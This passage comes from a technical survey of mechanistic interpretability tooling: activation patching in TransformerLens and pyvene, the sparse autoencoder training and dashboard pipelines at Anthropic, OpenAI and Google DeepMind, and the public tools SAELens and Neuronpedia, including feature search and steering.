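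_, japan = model.run_with_cache("The capital of Japan is")

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 4] = japan["blocks.8.hook_out"][:, 4]
    return activation

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital of France is",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_out", patch)])
```

In pyvene, the researcher only states where the replacement should happen:

```python
_, tok, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
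france = tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt")
japan = tok("The capital of Japan is", return_tensors="pt")

model = pv.IntervenableModel(
    {"layer": 8, "component": "block_output"}, model=gpt2)
_, patched = model(france, [japan], {"sources->base": 3})
```

With TransformerLens, the user runs the model twice, first to save the activations and then to call `patch` when the run reaches layer 8. pyvene carries out both runs itself, using one hook to save the activation and another to insert it. Here it returns GPT-2's final residual stream, so the researcher still has to multiply by the vocabulary matrix to get logits.

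The two programs give different positions for the same word. Both libraries count from zero, but TransformerLens by default adds a special token at the start of the text, which moves "France" from position 3 to position 4. The developers chose this default because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, but they warn that it is a common cause of errors. A researcher who copied the position from one program to the other would patch the wrong word and might conclude that the layer does not matter. The extra token can also change the results slightly, so an exact comparison requires turning it off.

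For a single patch, the choice is mostly a matter of taste. The function in TransformerLens can contain any Python code, so it is easy to add a condition or a measurement. A pyvene configuration is easier to share, because researchers can save the intervention with the model and upload both to Hugging Face, where others can load the same experiment. But researchers who need a new kind of intervention in pyvene also have to write it in Python.

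Configurations are more useful when an experiment has many parts. Wu and colleagues repeated a GPT-2 XL experiment on factual recall, which Zhang and Nanda had also studied, and wrote its main part in about 20 lines of code. They added noise to the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and then restored the activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. With 48 layers, seven token positions and three kinds of activation, this takes 1,008 patched runs. pyvene can also chain interventions by patching one run and then copying an activation from that run into another.

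Recurrent networks use the same module again for each token, so a simple hook on that module would act at every step. pyvene counts the steps and acts only at the one the researcher chose. Wu and colleagues write that previous hook-based libraries fail on such models, but this slightly overstates the problem, since a researcher could put a counter in their own hook function.

#### Interventions that learn

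In ordinary patching, the researcher decides what to replace. pyvene can also learn this from examples through distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and others had published in 2023. Its simplest version looks for one direction in the residual stream that carries a particular piece of information. If r is a vector of length one, the intervention turns the activation h of the first prompt into

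h′ = h + (r · s − r · h) r

where s is the activation of the second prompt. Only the part of h that lies along r changes. With h = (3, 1), s = (5, 4) and r = (1, 0), for example, the result is (5, 1).

At first r is random. The software patches the model with it, checks how much probability the model gives to the desired answer (here "Tokyo"), and adjusts r by gradient descent. It repeats this for many pairs of prompts, keeping the model's weights fixed. For GPT-2, this trains 768 numbers.

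Wu and colleagues used the method to look for gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model. Their prompts had the form "John walked because he", with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. At each layer and token position, they trained a DAS direction to make the model switch pronouns. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict gender from the activations. The probes were 100 percent accurate almost everywhere, but the DAS interventions succeeded in fewer places. Many activations therefore contained information about gender that the model did not seem to use when it chose the pronoun.

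A trained intervention is not conclusive either, because training may find a direction that produces the desired answer but that the model does not normally use. The vector in this experiment has 4,096 entries and there were only 57 names, so a direction could also fit these names but fail on others.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's flexibility makes it less efficient, and in 2024 they listed scaling to multiple GPUs and machines as future work. University researchers whose model was too large for one GPU therefore had to solve the scaling problem themselves before they could use pyvene's methods.

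## 2023 and 2024: feature pipelines inside the laboratories

TransformerLens and pyvene suit experiments on a handful of sentences, but training an SAE requires activations from billions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers had 100 TB of training data by the time they were working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, their October 2023 SAE paper. The paper studied a small transformer with only one layer.

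For an activation x, an SAE calculates the feature values f and the reconstruction x̂ as follows:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the SAE's matrices W and constants b to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps most entries of f at zero.

An SAE is a shallow network, so each training step is short and the next batch of data has to arrive quickly. The batches are also large, because an SAE receives each token as a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, whereas a language model receives it as a single integer. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that supplying the data fast enough therefore becomes a problem in itself.

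Anthropic's researchers moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They used each activation only once, so longer training required more data. In June 2024, a month after the paper, Anthropic described two parts of the software behind this work: a program for shuffling activations and a pipeline for producing feature dashboards.

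### Shuffling 100 TB

A model produces activations in the order of the text it reads, so a cookbook yields thousands of consecutive vectors from passages about food. An SAE trained on them in this order would adjust to food and then to the subject of the next document. Anthropic's researchers shuffled the activations to stop the SAE from learning patterns that came only from the order.

At first, all the data fit on one GPU and shuffling was trivial. When the data outgrew the available memory, the team chose a method it could write quickly. The software fixed a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among multiple jobs. Each job read all the data, picked out the vectors in its share, and wrote them in their new order. This took hours, and later days. Shuffling had become what Anthropic calls "a major headache" by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used 100 TB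 of data (100 billion vectors of 1 KB each).

If each job can hold 100 GB in memory, putting 100 TB in order takes 1,000 jobs. Each job reads all 100 TB, so together they read 100 petabytes.

The team found a better method in a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street and extended it to several passes. With 100 GB of memory per job, it works as follows:

1. Each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 GB of the data, shuffles it in memory and writes it out as 100 files of 1 GB. The first files from all the jobs form one pile of 1 TB, the second files form another, and so on. The first pile will fill the first hundredth of the final order, but its contents still need shuffling.
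2. The jobs treat each of the 100 piles in the same way. Ten jobs share a pile of 1 TB and split it into 100 smaller piles of 10 GB.
3. A pile of 10 GB fits in memory, so one job can read it, shuffle it and write out the final result.

Each pass reads the data once, so three passes read 300 TB. The following figures assume that the storage system can supply 1 GB per second to each of 1,000 jobs.

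| | Every job reads everything | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Read by each job | 100 TB | 300 GB |
| Read in total | 100 PB | 300 TB |
| Written in total | 100 TB | 300 TB |
| Time spent reading | about 28 hours | 5 minutes |

The number of passes grows slowly with the size of the data. In Anthropic's example, two passes are enough for 10 TB, three for 1 PB and four for 100 PB. The resulting order is slightly more even than a truly random one, because each pile receives exactly the same amount from every job, but this is unlikely to matter for an SAE.

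An SAE may not need a complete shuffle. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations only within buckets of about a million. For the mid-sized model in their study, a million activations take about 14 GB, which one machine can hold. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the SAEs much, but they did not test this systematically. If they were right, a small group does not need Anthropic's method.

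### Dashboards for millions of features

Researchers can do little with a trained SAE until they can see what its features respond to. To show this, Anthropic's researchers computed dashboards from a dataset of 100 million tokens. For an SAE with a million features, that means 100 trillion feature values, though nearly all are zero. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

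The whole computation originally ran as a single job. By June 2024 it had four stages:

1. **Search.** The software divides the work by both data and features, so that each job handles some of the tokens and some of the features. For every feature, the job keeps the K tokens that activate it most strongly and 10 × K random tokens that activate it.
2. **Merging.** The work is now divided by feature alone. Each job combines the lists from all parts of the dataset and selects the final examples.
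3. **Gathering.** The work is divided by data again. Each job goes through its part of the saved activations and copies those that the examples need into separate files, one for each group of features.
4. **Display.** Each job opens the file for its group, calculates how strongly each feature responds to the tokens around every example, and writes the results in a format that the dashboard website can read.

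Dividing the search by feature works because a feature's value depends only on the activation and that feature's own row of W_enc, so each job needs only the rows for its own features. No job had to run the language model again because the team had saved the model's activations in S3, Amazon's online storage service.

The random examples matter because the strongest activations alone can make a feature look more specific than it is. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but whose weaker activations were also on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

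The previous version had no gathering stage. Each job took a group of features and loaded the activations around their examples directly, but the examples were scattered across the dataset. If K is 20, a million features can have up to 220 million examples, more than there are tokens. A job with 1,000 features would need 220,000 of them, on average about 450 tokens apart, so it would have to make a huge number of tiny reads or go through nearly the whole dataset. The gathering stage reads each part of the data once, from start to finish, and produces files that contain only what the last stage needs. This requires more writing, since several groups may need the same activation.

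The shuffle solves a similar problem. In both cases, the team replaced scattered reads, or repeated reads of all the data, with a few sequential passes. Anthropic did not present either solution as new, and said that better and faster versions of the shuffle surely existed.

### OpenAI: Transformer Debugger and SAEs for GPT-4

OpenAI had started with single neurons, using GPT-4 in 2023 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* announced the release of these explanations, along with tools for viewing them and code for producing and scoring new ones.

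In March 2024 the company's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger, a graphical tool for finding out why a small language model prefers one token to another. It works with neurons, attention heads and SAE features. In *Transformer Debugger* (2024), Mossing, Bills and colleagues demonstrated it on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary".

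The researcher enters the prompt and the two tokens to compare, here "Mary" and "John". The tool identifies the components that contribute to the difference, shows automatically written explanations of what activates them, and traces connections between them. The researcher can switch components off and see how the answer changes, without writing any code. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called the tool a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually, according to InfoQ (2024).

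Later work at OpenAI describes how to find the relevant SAE features for such a comparison. The software runs the prompt and then calculates, in a backward pass, how much a small change in each feature would alter the logit difference (LD). It ranks the features by

score = a × ∂LD/∂a

where a is the feature's activation. If a is 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the score is 1.5, so switching the feature off should lower the logit difference by about 1.5. One backward pass scores every feature, whereas testing them individually takes a separate run for each. The score assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the activation, which may be badly wrong, so it is worth checking the highest-ranked features by switching them off.

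Like Garçon, Transformer Debugger runs the model on a server and gives the researcher a separate program, in this case a website. The public version was for much smaller models. SourceForge's *Transformer Debugger* page lists hooks for GPT-2 models, prepared activation datasets and an MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the code.

#### Sixteen million features

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. The SAE was too large for one GPU, so the team split it 512 ways, with roughly 31,000 features in each part.

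Their SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK makes it easy to control how many features are active, but it complicates dividing the work among GPUs. Each GPU could apply ReLU to its own features independently, but TopK requires comparing values across GPUs to find the k largest in the whole SAE. To limit this traffic, each GPU sends only a restricted number of candidates.

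TopK also makes most of the arithmetic unnecessary. One of the SAEs for GPT-2 small has 131,072 features, of which 32 are active on each token, or one in 4,096. Ordinary matrix multiplication would include all the zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip them in four of the six main operations of a training step. They reduced the computation in a fifth operation by adding up the gradients across the batch before multiplying. Only the encoder's forward pass still needs the full computation, because the software has to calculate every feature value before it can pick the largest. If the other five operations took no time, training would be six times as fast. Gao and colleagues estimate that an unoptimised implementation can be about ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes, but some of that difference comes from other improvements.

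Changes to the training method also reduced the waste from dead features, which never become active again and tend to accumulate in large SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65 percent of the features in their largest SAE were dead, meaning that they had not been active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues, who used nearly the same definition, reduced the share to 7 percent in their 16-million-feature SAE. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training objective that trained dead features to account for whatever the active ones missed. The added objective increased computation by only about 10 percent.

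OpenAI's SAE therefore had about 15 million live features, while Anthropic's, which was twice the size, had about 12 million. The two SAEs were for different models and their features may differ in quality, so the higher count does not mean OpenAI's was better. But the comparison shows how much computing power a group can waste without the right training method, and outsiders could copy OpenAI's method from its paper.

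OpenAI's researchers still lacked the computing power to train the largest SAE until it stopped improving. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Better engineering had made the SAE larger, but it still left out much of what GPT-4 computed.

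The paper describes training in much more detail than the supply of data. It credits Henk Tillman with work on the infrastructure for collecting activations and another colleague with improving an earlier program for loading them, but it does not explain how that system stored or moved the data for 40 billion tokens.

OpenAI released its SAEs for GPT-2 small, training code and a website for viewing features. The website also shows features from the large SAE for GPT-4, but OpenAI did not release that SAE, so outsiders could not run it on new text. Visitors to Microscope in 2020 had a similar limitation. The example code in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* repository imports TransformerLens. The public website Neuronpedia also hosts the GPT-2 small SAEs.

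### Google DeepMind: the storage behind Gemma Scope

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open-weight models, and on a few layers of the 27B version. In each layer of the two smaller models, they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They argued that a complete set of SAEs was essential for tracing computations through a model.

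The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3 did, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

For one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 110 TB. This is slightly more than the whole dataset that Anthropic's researchers had struggled with, and the two smaller Gemma 2 models together have 204 such locations. Lieberum and colleagues stored every value in 4 bytes; using 2 would have halved the total. They found that lower precision made almost no difference when running a trained SAE, but did not report testing it during training.

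The team stored the activations on disk instead of regenerating them for every SAE. They calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also let the researchers retrain an SAE or try another level of sparsity without repeating that work, which mattered because the main release has about five levels of sparsity for each SAE. They add that generating activations during training is better for people who have little disk space or slow disks, or who already know exactly which settings they want.

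Reading the data back fast enough was the next problem. In one example, eight TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 per second. At this rate, 8 billion activations take about a day. If they come from Gemma 2 9B, at nearly 14 KB each, the disks have to supply about 1.25 GB per second, and five SAEs training separately on the same activations would need more than 6 GB per second.

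The team put data servers between the disks and the training jobs. For each location in the model, several servers each read a different part of the data and kept batches in memory. All the jobs for that location took batches from the same servers, so five SAEs could share a single read of the disks. The servers continually replaced the oldest batches with new ones.

Some jobs ran more slowly than others or crashed, so each job recorded the batches it had processed, and the servers could go through the dataset again to supply those it had missed. SAEs therefore did not always receive the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less exact. Lieberum and colleagues considered this well worth the gain in efficiency.

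The release included a tutorial and the SAE weights, under a licence that allows anyone to use and adapt them. Google DeepMind also released Mishax, a small library that János Kramár had written to connect the team's software to new Gemma models. The company did not release the code that trained the SAEs or the larger interpretability codebase it was built on. It relied on Neuronpedia's team for the interactive demonstration and the dashboards.

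### What other groups could reuse

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering described | shuffle, dashboard pipeline | splitting a large SAE, sparse arithmetic | storage, data servers |
| Software released | none of the pipeline | SAE training code, feature viewer, Transformer Debugger | Mishax |
| SAE weights released | none for Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 |
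| Features to view online | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Gemma 2, through Neuronpedia |

Much of the engineering works at any scale. A group with one machine can shuffle its data in multiple passes, skip the zeros in an SAE's computations, or use OpenAI's method for reducing dead features. Anthropic's dashboard pipeline would also be manageable for a smaller model. At one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for 100 million tokens take up about 820 GB, which fits on a single disk or in storage rented from Amazon.

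The scale was much harder to copy. Google DeepMind's activations would fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 TB each, and the disks also had to be fast enough for many SAEs training at once. OpenAI's largest SAE needed hundreds of GPUs working together. Some finer tuning, such as how best to divide an SAE among TPUs, depended on the laboratory's own hardware.

Research on SAEs does not always require this scale. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares new SAEs with those from Gemma Scope, and some of the new ones were trained on activations from only 50 million tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. At 4 bytes per value, those activations take up about 460 GB, which a university group can handle, although results from so little data may not hold for larger SAEs.

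Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024 and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. In its recruitment post, the company predicted that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability. It had a reason to stress this when recruiting, but the days it had lost to shuffling support the prediction. Its researchers often switched between experiments and engineering, and they improved the infrastructure for an idea only after the idea had shown promise. An outside group could read how the shuffle worked in a few minutes, but it still had to write, test and maintain its own version.

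Google DeepMind published trained SAEs, which saved other researchers much of the work of collecting activations and training SAEs themselves. Researchers studying a model without published SAEs still had to do both.

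## From 2023: SAELens and Neuronpedia

A researcher who wants to study features in an open-weight model has to collect activations, train an SAE on them and find out what each feature responds to. Two public projects cover these tasks. Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin wrote SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up what neurons and features respond to. Both now belong to Decode Research, and Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

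### Training an SAE with SAELens

The researcher starts with a configuration that names the model, the hook point, the text dataset, the number of training tokens and the design of the SAE. The main example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses the MLP output of a one-layer model of simple children's stories. The SAE has 16,384 features for activations of width 1,024. It trains for 30,000 steps on 4,096 activations each, or about 123 million tokens in total. The library then works as follows:

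1. It streams the text from Hugging Face, which means that it downloads a little at a time. Training can start immediately, and the dataset does not have to fit on the researcher's disk.
2. It runs the model on passages of 256 tokens and collects the activations at the hook point.
3. It puts the activations in a memory buffer, which mixes those from different texts.
4. It takes batches from the buffer and adjusts the SAE.
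5. At regular intervals it records how well the SAE is doing.

In 2026, the SAELens documentation recommends the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAE designs for most purposes. It labels three older designs "legacy": one that penalizes active features, a variant of it called Gated, and OpenAI's TopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, instead of the number for each token. With k = 100 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 409,600 largest feature values, so one token might have 150 active features and another only 50.

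In a BatchTopK SAE, a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch, which causes a problem after training. SAELens therefore saves the SAE in JumpReLU form, in which each feature has a threshold and any value below it becomes zero. Users can then run the SAE on a single sentence.

In the documentation, the developers also warn that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 2-byte number format, though they are unsure why. They suggest switching off the centring that TransformerLens applies to a model's weights. Anyone who uses the library to upload an SAE to Hugging Face also uploads the SAE's settings, which others can copy as a starting point.

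The developers say one A100 GPU can usually train a "decent" SAE for a real language model within hours. They don't define "decent", and the time depends on the model and the number of tokens. JumpReLU with its original training objective, for instance, works best with at least 2 billion tokens. Still, most university groups can get access to a single GPU.

### A buffer instead of a full shuffle

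Anthropic's researchers had saved 100 TB of activations and shuffled them all. SAELens doesn't need to save activations to disk. It fills a buffer with activations, shuffles them, trains on half of them, replaces that half with new ones and shuffles again.

One example in the documentation uses a buffer that holds 100,000 activations. For Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 values per token, a buffer of this size takes about 0.9 GB of memory at 4 bytes per value. Saving the activations for a billion tokens would take 9.2 TB of disk space.

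The buffer mixes less thoroughly than a full shuffle. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens. When a document has just entered a buffer of 100,000 activations, a batch of 4,096 contains about 41 of its tokens on average. After a full shuffle of a billion tokens, nearly every token in the batch would come from a different document.

The buffer also mixes only activations that arrive at about the same time. An activation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying through ten rounds, during which half a million new ones arrive. If a dataset of a billion tokens starts with cookbooks and ends with contracts, the SAE still trains on the cookbooks first and the contracts last. Shuffling the text beforehand fixes this, and is much easier than shuffling activations because a token takes up about 4 bytes as text data and 9,216 bytes as an activation of Gemma 2 2B. SAELens's program for preparing datasets has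 an option to shuffle the text.

SAELens can also save activations to disk for people who want to compare training settings, since the same activations can be used to train many SAEs, as Google DeepMind did. The saev package, for SAEs on vision models, saves activations as the first step of its normal workflow.

Researchers may also need less storage than they thought. In tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with three SAE designs, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*) found that an SAE's quality depends mainly on how many different activations it sees. Beyond a certain number, reusing activations worked as well as collecting new ones. A small group could therefore save a limited set and reuse it, which would make Anthropic's 100 TB shuffle even less relevant to them.

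### Checking the result

During training, SAELens records the squared reconstruction error, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE explains, and the numbers of active and dead features. Researchers can add their own tests.

None of these measures shows whether an SAE has found the model's true features. An SAE could reconstruct activations well from features that mix several concepts, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare them with. SAELens now includes SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset built from about 16,000 known features, so researchers can check how many of them an SAE recovers. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports results for five SAE designs. The test's value depends on how closely the artificial data resembles a real model's activations, so a design that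 does well on it may do worse on a language model.

### Using an SAE that someone else trained

SAELens users can load pretrained SAEs instead of training their own. For example, the `from_pretrained` method loads an SAE for Gemma 2 2B from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, given the name of the collection and the SAE's layer and size. The `encode` method then turns each token's 2,304 activation values into 16,384 feature values, most of them zero.

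SAELens, now in version 6, works with TransformerLens, Hugging Face's Transformers, NNsight (another library for reading and changing activations) and any other PyTorch model, because the SAE needs only an activation vector of the right width. The developers recommend TransformerLens for training, but SAELens also accepts language models directly from Hugging Face. Researchers with an unusual model can write a function that supplies the activations and use SAELens for the training. The documentation gives examples for a text classifier and an image model.

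Two other public libraries do much the same job as SAELens. dictionary_learning, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, collects activations through NNsight and keeps them in a buffer. sparsify, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is simpler, with fewer settings. It runs the model during training instead of saving activations, and it can load the SAEs for all of a model's layers with one call. SAELens has the widest choice of designs and the closest connection to Neuronpedia.

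### Neuronpedia: from a game to a research site

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that it combined data and code from OpenAI with data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's website of texts that activate neurons. Lin wanted people to write better explanations than GPT-4 had, and hoped to use them to train models that explain neurons. He turned the task into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and a shop.

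Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it on Bloom's advice and turned the site into a service for researchers working with SAEs.

These researchers needed feature dashboards. Anthropic had published dashboards with its first SAE paper but kept the pipeline that produced them private. Callum McDougall reproduced them in an open-source library, SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia used for its own pages. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small were the first on the new site.

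Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a dashboard showing the texts that activate a feature most strongly, the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most, and automatic explanations of the feature. Users can vote on explanations, write their own, comment on the feature and add it to a list. Every feature has its own web address, as neurons do in OpenAI's Microscope. Neuronpedia can also run the model on new text, which Microscope cannot do.

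Neuronpedia opened an API in March 2024 and calls it the world's first for interpretability. Goodfire described its service, Ember, as the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. But Ember's announcement mentions Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, so Ember came later.

Goodfire's SAE demo and API have been deprecated, according to a February 2026 note on the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire had also published the SAE weights, so outside researchers kept access to the features after the service ended. They can still use the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia.

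Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025. Until then, Lin's team had done most of the programming needed to add a new research method to the site, and they could not keep up with every collaboration. Researchers can now add functions themselves or run a private copy with their own models and SAEs. The release came with more than 4 TB of data covering 11 models, over 60 million features and other directions, and over 50 million explanations. Lin warned that outsiders might find the code hard to use because the documentation was incomplete.

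### What the site offers in late 2026

Neuronpedia has more than five terabytes of data and advertises a search across 50 million features and other vectors. The 50 million figure looks out of date, because Gemma Scope 2 alone accounts for more than 64 million. Users can search by the wording of an explanation, or enter a text to find the features that respond to it most. They can also steer models and download the data. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, none of this requires any setup or a GPU.

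The site also returned to neurons in November 2026, when it announced pages for 8.6 million of them, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. That month it also added *ICA Lens*, which uses independent component analysis, an older statistical method, to look for meaningful directions without an SAE.

Neuronpedia does not offer every function for every model on the list. Pages with stored examples need only storage, but steering and testing a feature on new text need GPUs to run the model. In 2025, for example, Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* offered dashboards for EleutherAI's SAE but no live tests. The following table draws mainly on Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, and on later announcements.

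| Model | Features to browse | Live functions announced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no SAE in the list of releases | Jacobian Lens, in a demonstration of August 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | layer 50 | tests, search by text, steering |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma Scope 2 | live inference for Gemma 3, sizes unspecified |
| Gemma 2 27B | layers 10, 22 and 34 | none with the dashboards in November 2025 |
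| gpt-oss-20b | SAEs by Andy Arditi | tests; steering planned for mid-November 2025 |

The Jacobian Lens is an Anthropic method that shows which concepts are present in a model's activations at each token. Neuronpedia also lists the models Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B.

When live tests for Llama 3.3 70B started, one request could contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, which is enough to test an idea about a feature but too little to study long documents. In August 2026 Neuronpedia moved its live functions to a faster program, interp-engine, which allowed it to raise such limits (Lin, *Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026).

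### One feature from search to steering

Feature 3126 in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B seems to have something to do with magic spells. Neuronpedia shows three automatic explanations for it. Two mention spells, one of them in a gaming context, while the third is "Code snippets or game-related text snippets". A researcher could investigate it in four steps:

1. The researcher searches the explanations for "spells" and opens the feature's dashboard.
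2. They read the strongest examples and the tokens that the feature makes more likely.
3. They test the feature on new text. A passage from a novel in which a witch casts a spell contains magic but no game, and a review of a racing game contains a game but no magic. If only the novel activates the feature, the third explanation is wrong. A sentence about how to spell a name would show whether the feature responds to the word itself.
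4. They steer the model with the feature and ask it an ordinary question. The site shows the normal reply and the steered one next to each other.

The third step shows what activates the feature, and the fourth shows how it affects the output. A feature can activate reliably on spells and still have little influence on what the model writes.

Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes three ways to change an activation h with a vector v and a strength α. If v has length one, they amount to:

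- simple addition: h′ = h + αv
- orthogonal decomposition: h′ = h + (α − 1)(h · v)v
- projection cap: h′ = h − max(0, h · v − α)v

With h = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the three methods give (5, 1), (6, 1) and (2, 1). Addition, the default, shifts every activation by the same amount. The second method multiplies the activation's component along v, so it has no effect when that component is zero. The third changes an activation only if its component along v is too large.

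Users can repeat an experiment exactly by fixing the random seed, and share the result as a link. Neuronpedia stores the results of live searches and steering, so it can show a shared page again without using a GPU.

The API accepts 240 steering requests an hour, so trying all 16,384 features of this SAE once would take more than 68 hours. A researcher with a GPU would do better to download the SAE and run it through SAELens. The website is more useful earlier, for finding out whether a feature is worth a larger experiment.

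A researcher who searches Neuronpedia may still not know which SAE to use, as there may be dozens for one model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which the user describes a concept and the program suggests SAEs that are likely to have features for it. The user can then browse the features, test them on text and steer the model with them in linked windows.

### SAEs from Google, Alibaba and Goodfire

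Ready-made SAEs spare outsiders most of the computation and storage needed to train their own. A Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B takes up about 300 MB, which anyone can download in minutes. Google DeepMind trained each SAE on at least 4 billion tokens, and the model's activations for 4 billion tokens take up about 37 TB. An online course at Northeastern University tells students that they don't need to understand the details of SAE training, only what the resulting features are.

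Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a second collection in December 2025, for Gemma 3. It includes transcoders as well as SAEs and covers all sizes of the model. As an illustration, the company asked a model about its favourite activities. The model normally began by saying that a language model has no preferences, but with a set of "pirate" features active, it answered that it liked plundering for treasure.

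Google DeepMind again left the dashboards to Neuronpedia. At the end of January 2026, Chanin and colleagues reported that the SAE weights were final but Neuronpedia was still adding dashboards and explanations for some models. They hoped to finish by mid-February. Even with trained SAEs and Google DeepMind as a partner, Neuronpedia needed about two more months to finish the public tools.

Neuronpedia hosts Qwen Scope, which Alibaba supplied for its Qwen models, and SAEs that Chanin, Karvonen and others trained independently for models of the same family, so outsiders who don't like Alibaba's choices have alternatives for some Qwen models.

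Researchers may well need to train their own SAEs, because a downloaded SAE comes with choices they cannot change, such as the layer it was trained on. Goodfire published a single SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, at layer 50 of 80. A researcher who wants to study layer 30 has to train a new SAE or use a different model. Users of Gemma Scope have the same problem with the 27B model.

The number of features and the sparsity are also fixed. Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* shows one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, about 114 of which are active on an average token. Users can only choose among the several sizes and levels of sparsity that Google DeepMind offers. Chanin wanted a different design for Gemma 2 2B, with features in nested groups from general to specific, so he trained his own SAEs. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 20-res-matryoshka-dc* shows one with 32,768 features and a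 target of 40 active per token.

The training text also affects which features an SAE learns, but its effect is harder to notice. Google's PAIR research group mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found that many were about programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code. An SAE of the same size trained on medical texts might contain more useful features for studying how Gemma handles medical advice. A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since the SAE may not have learned it.

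Users can change the explanations and dashboards, because these are separate from the SAE. They can also continue training the SAE, which Gemma Scope's licence permits, but then they have to collect activations.

### When explanations mislead

People can't carefully study 50 million features, so most explanations on Neuronpedia come from language models that read the text that activates each feature most strongly. Different models can explain the same feature very differently. For feature 3142 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini gave "mathematical symbols and notation used in equations", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "Code or mathematical expressions" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave "citations and medical text". A researcher who searches for medical features could find this one and draw the wrong conclusion.

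Another feature, number 2878 in layer 20, has explanations about code and formatting, about tokens that come before numbers, and about numbers and separators. Neuronpedia gives no scores for them. The explanations could be different descriptions of the same pattern. These two features are too few to show how often explanations conflict across the site.

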